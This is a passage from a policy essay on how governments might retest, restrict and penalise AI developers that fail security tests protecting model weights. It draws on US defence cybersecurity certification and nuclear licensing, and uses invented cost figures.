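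Expiry is automatic, so it doesn't depend on an official being willing to act against an important supplier. Slow repairs don't delay the next full assessment, which is due three years after the date of the conditional status. The government can also assess a company that has already passed, and a bad result overrides the pass. A company has 21 days to appeal against a government-run assessment.

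### The suspension of Phase II

The first phase of the programme relied on self-assessment. A second phase, due on November 10, 2026, would have moved towards certification by outside assessors. On July 13 the Pentagon suspended it. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) attributed the suspension to "prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens" that were forcing innovative companies out of the defence industry.

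Companies must still protect the information and assess themselves, and the government still conducts some assessments. But under the DoD CIO's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures*, officials may not require private or government certification in new contracts and must remove the requirement from existing ones. The 180-day rule remains in the regulations, but most companies now decide for themselves whether they have met it.

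SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that more than half of over 1,100 industry responses supported the pause. It is less clear that certification itself caused the companies' high costs. *CMMC Pause*, a summary of press reports by the security company Hive Systems, describes internal Pentagon summaries of 997 responses. Some complained about assessors' fees, but many pointed to software licences, specialised systems and paperwork. Much of that is the cost of security that their contracts already required.

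There may also have been too few assessors. *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Pentagon cited a shortage, although the official announcement did not mention one. In March, GAO had found that the department had not documented how it would cope if private assessors could not meet demand. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and so has an interest in the outcome, told the Pentagon that there is no substitute for third-party assessment.

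By late October, a Pentagon task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps for the programme. Hive Systems lists new timelines for fixing gaps and a narrower restart of Phase II among the options, none of which had been approved.

The argument about cost is much weaker for leading AI developers, which are few and rich, than for thousands of small manufacturers, but it does apply to the developers' suppliers. The contractor whose account exposed the weights might employ ten people. If the developer wants to keep using that contractor, it may have to pay for the contractor's security.

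### What the retest should cover

A closeout assessment limited to the failed requirements works well for a checklist, where an assessor can confirm that a company now encrypts its laptops, but less well for a break-in test. If testers got in through a contractor's account and retry only that account after the developer closes it, the developer will pass even if a second supplier has the same access.

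But if the testers can try any route, a good team will nearly always find something eventually. A team with a 10% chance each week of finding a new way to the weights would succeed in 34% of four-week tests and 94% of six-month tests. So before the retest begins, the government has to fix its length and the skill of the attackers that the team imitates.

In a sensible retest, the testers would spend a few days repeating the original attack and close variants of it, such as attacks through other suppliers' accounts, then four weeks trying whatever routes they liked. Any new weakness would get its own grade and would prolong the restriction only if it was serious enough to justify one by itself. Without that limit, a developer could fix everything the government had asked it to fix and still be restricted because of a trivial flaw.

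The original testers are the best people to repeat the original attack, since they know exactly what they did. The government should mostly use new testers for the open part, because the first team is likely to search where it searched before, and the developer's staff have had months to study its methods. New testers need time to learn the network, though, and each extra team means more people know how to steal the weights. The government should choose both teams.

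If the government can afford two teams working separately, it can estimate how many weaknesses both missed. Suppose one team finds ten weaknesses, the other finds eight, and four are on both lists. The second team found 40% of what the first team found. If it also found 40% of all the weaknesses, there are about 20 in total, and both teams missed about six of them. The real total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

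### When the restriction should end

It is better to give a developer a deadline for repairs and lift the restriction on training only when it passes the retest than to let the restriction expire on a set date. A deadline puts pressure on a company with a conditional certification, because the company loses its status if it has not finished its repairs by day 180. But if a restriction on training expired after 180 days, a developer could wait without fixing its network.

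The developer does not have to prove that its security is perfect. In the earlier invented example, pausing a training run cost $400 million a month and avoided an extra loss of $30 billion if a theft occurred, so the pause is worthwhile only while the monthly chance of theft is above about 1.3%. No retest can measure that chance so precisely, but the government should still ask how much risk remains instead of counting finished repairs.

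Release on proof also requires the government to have testers available. A month's wait for a retest would cost this developer another $400 million, far more than the wages of a test team. The law could require the retest to start within two weeks of the developer's request. If the government missed that date, lifting the pause automatically would expose the weights just because the government was short of staff. It would be safer to require a named senior official to renew the pause in writing every two weeks, with reasons that the developer could challenge in court. Similarly, the clearance rules already require an agency to formally accept the risk when it wants a company to have a limited clearance for a single contract.

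### Lifting restrictions in stages

Developers rarely finish all their repairs at once, and the government can lift restrictions as testers confirm each one. The certification rules assign a status to a particular computer system, and the clearance rules treat branch offices separately. A developer could likewise resume training at a rebuilt data centre while an older one stayed restricted.

The cost test usually means lifting the most expensive restriction before the mildest, because an expensive restriction needs a large risk to justify it. The table continues the invented example, in which the bar on copies at new sites costs $30 million a month. It assumes that repairs reduce the added risk from new sites in proportion to the overall risk.

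| Monthly chance of theft | Benefit of pausing training | Benefit of barring new copies of the current model | Benefit of barring new copies of the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $600 million | $80 million | $200 million |
| 1% | $300 million | $40 million | $100 million |
| 0.5% | $150 million | $20 million | $50 million |

Once repairs have halved the risk, the government should let training resume but keep the bar on new copies. When the risk falls to 0.5%, it could allow new copies of the current model but should still bar copies of the next one, which would cause more harm if stolen. Lifting both restrictions together would be a mistake, because resuming training makes the less burdensome one, the bar on copies, more valuable.

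### A second failure

The government's response to a failed retest should depend on what failed. If the repair held but the testers found an unrelated weakness, the developer needs a new repair deadline and perhaps a longer restriction. If the original attack route still works, the developer's other repairs are in doubt too, as they would be at a nuclear plant.

In that case the developer should no longer qualify for a narrow retest. A contractor whose conditional status expires has to earn a new one instead of going back to its old list of gaps, and a developer could similarly face a full test of its defences. Before that test, outside engineers chosen by the government and paid by the developer should check every repair. The restriction could also widen, for instance to cover the next training run as well as the current one.

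If the same repair failed a third time, the closest equivalent to revocation would be to make the developer move its most dangerous weights to a secure site run by another organisation and delete its own copies. That would be drastic, and the transfer would carry its own risks, but after three failures there would be little reason to trust the developer's promise to do better.

### How a pass becomes out of date

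Suppose a developer makes one significant change every two weeks, such as opening a data centre, hiring a supplier or giving a new AI agent permission to read the weights. If one change in 50 opens a new route, the chance of at least one new route is 23% after six months, 41% after a year and 79% after three years. The three-year interval used for nuclear plants and defence contractors would be much too long.

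The defence rules partly address this. At Level 3, companies must run penetration tests (simulated break-ins) at least once a year or when they make significant security changes. *Subpart 204.75* of the defence procurement rules treats a conditional status as current only if it is no more than 180 days old and the company's compliance has not changed since. The company must also affirm that it has complied continuously. SC Media reported that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, wants the programme to rely less on assessments made at a single point in time.

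"Significant" needs a definition, because a developer in a hurry will be tempted to call every change minor. The government and the developer should agree on a list of significant changes before the retest. It could include a new site that holds weights, a new supplier with access to them, a new way for staff to log in, and any increase in the limit on outbound data. Each would lead to a short test of the part that changed, in addition to a full test every year.

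Records can show whether anything on the list happened. Contractors with outside certification have to keep the evidence for six years and compute a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A developer could hash its network settings on the day it passes. If the hashes no longer match six months later, inspectors know the settings have changed and can ask how.

A pass can also become outdated even if the network stays the same. If attackers acquire better AI tools, or the developer trains a model that more capable thieves want, the old test may have imitated weaker attackers than the developer now faces.

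### Penalties for failing and for hiding a failure

Failing a test should not alone lead to a fine, because a developer, like a nuclear licensee, can fail without breaking any rule. The developer also doesn't need the threat of a fine to take the test seriously, since a pause can cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. A fine makes more sense if the developer failed because it skipped a protection the law required or ignored a weakness it knew about.

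A developer that misses a deadline should face a penalty that grows every day and exceeds whatever it saves by waiting. The government can postpone the deadline if a hardware supplier causes the delay, the developer reports it in advance, and the temporary protections still work.

Concealment and false statements should bring by far the heaviest penalties. A regulator can respond to a weakness it knows about, but a lie about a repair can put an unprotected model back in use and corrupt later decisions that rely on it. Lying is also a choice, so a penalty is more likely to deter it than to prevent an honest engineering mistake.

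The penalty for lying has to be large because lies often go undetected. If hiding a weakness avoids a one-month pause that would cost $400 million, and the chance of getting caught is 20%, the developer still gains on average by lying unless the fine is at least $2 billion. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too small. Personal liability for the executive who signed the statement may work better than a large fine, which shareholders would mostly pay.

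Self-assessment makes this more important. *CMMC Updates*, from NCMBC, notes that a contractor's signed affirmation is a representation to the government, and concludes that enforcement now depends more on accurate self-assessments than it did before the suspension.

A serious objection to heavy penalties for false statements is that frightened staff may write less down, or let lawyers remove anything useful from their reports. The heaviest penalties should therefore require proof that someone knew the statement was false or deliberately avoided finding out. A developer that promptly corrects an honest error should face no penalty.

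### Who should learn of a failure

The people who can act on the information need it first. If the testers got in through storage software that other developers also use, those developers and the software's maker should hear about it within a day. They need the technical details but not the name of the developer that failed. A government agency should pass on the warning, because a developer may hesitate to help its rivals.

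Some customers also need to know immediately. A cloud company that stores a copy of the weights has to close the same route, and a hospital whose records were on the exposed network may have to protect its patients. A customer who only uses the chatbot can't do anything about the storage servers, so they can wait for the public notice.

Legislators should receive a confidential report that gives each developer's name, its grade and the state of its repairs. Without this report, they cannot tell whether the regulator is enforcing the law or whether the law is too weak.

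The government could publish the developer's name, grade and retest result but keep the testers' route secret, as the NRC could do for nuclear plants. It should normally wait to publish until the developer has made the repair, but no longer than perhaps six months after the test. Without that limit, the developer slowest to make repairs would keep its failure secret the longest.

Publishing a notice about an unrepaired network would still show thieves where to look. If the danger were severe, an official could delay publication for a fixed period and explain the decision to legislators.

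Defence contractors may not use their facility clearances in advertising. A similar rule for AI developers would stop them from presenting a test they passed a year ago as proof that their weights are safe, and would give them one less reason to press for an easy test.
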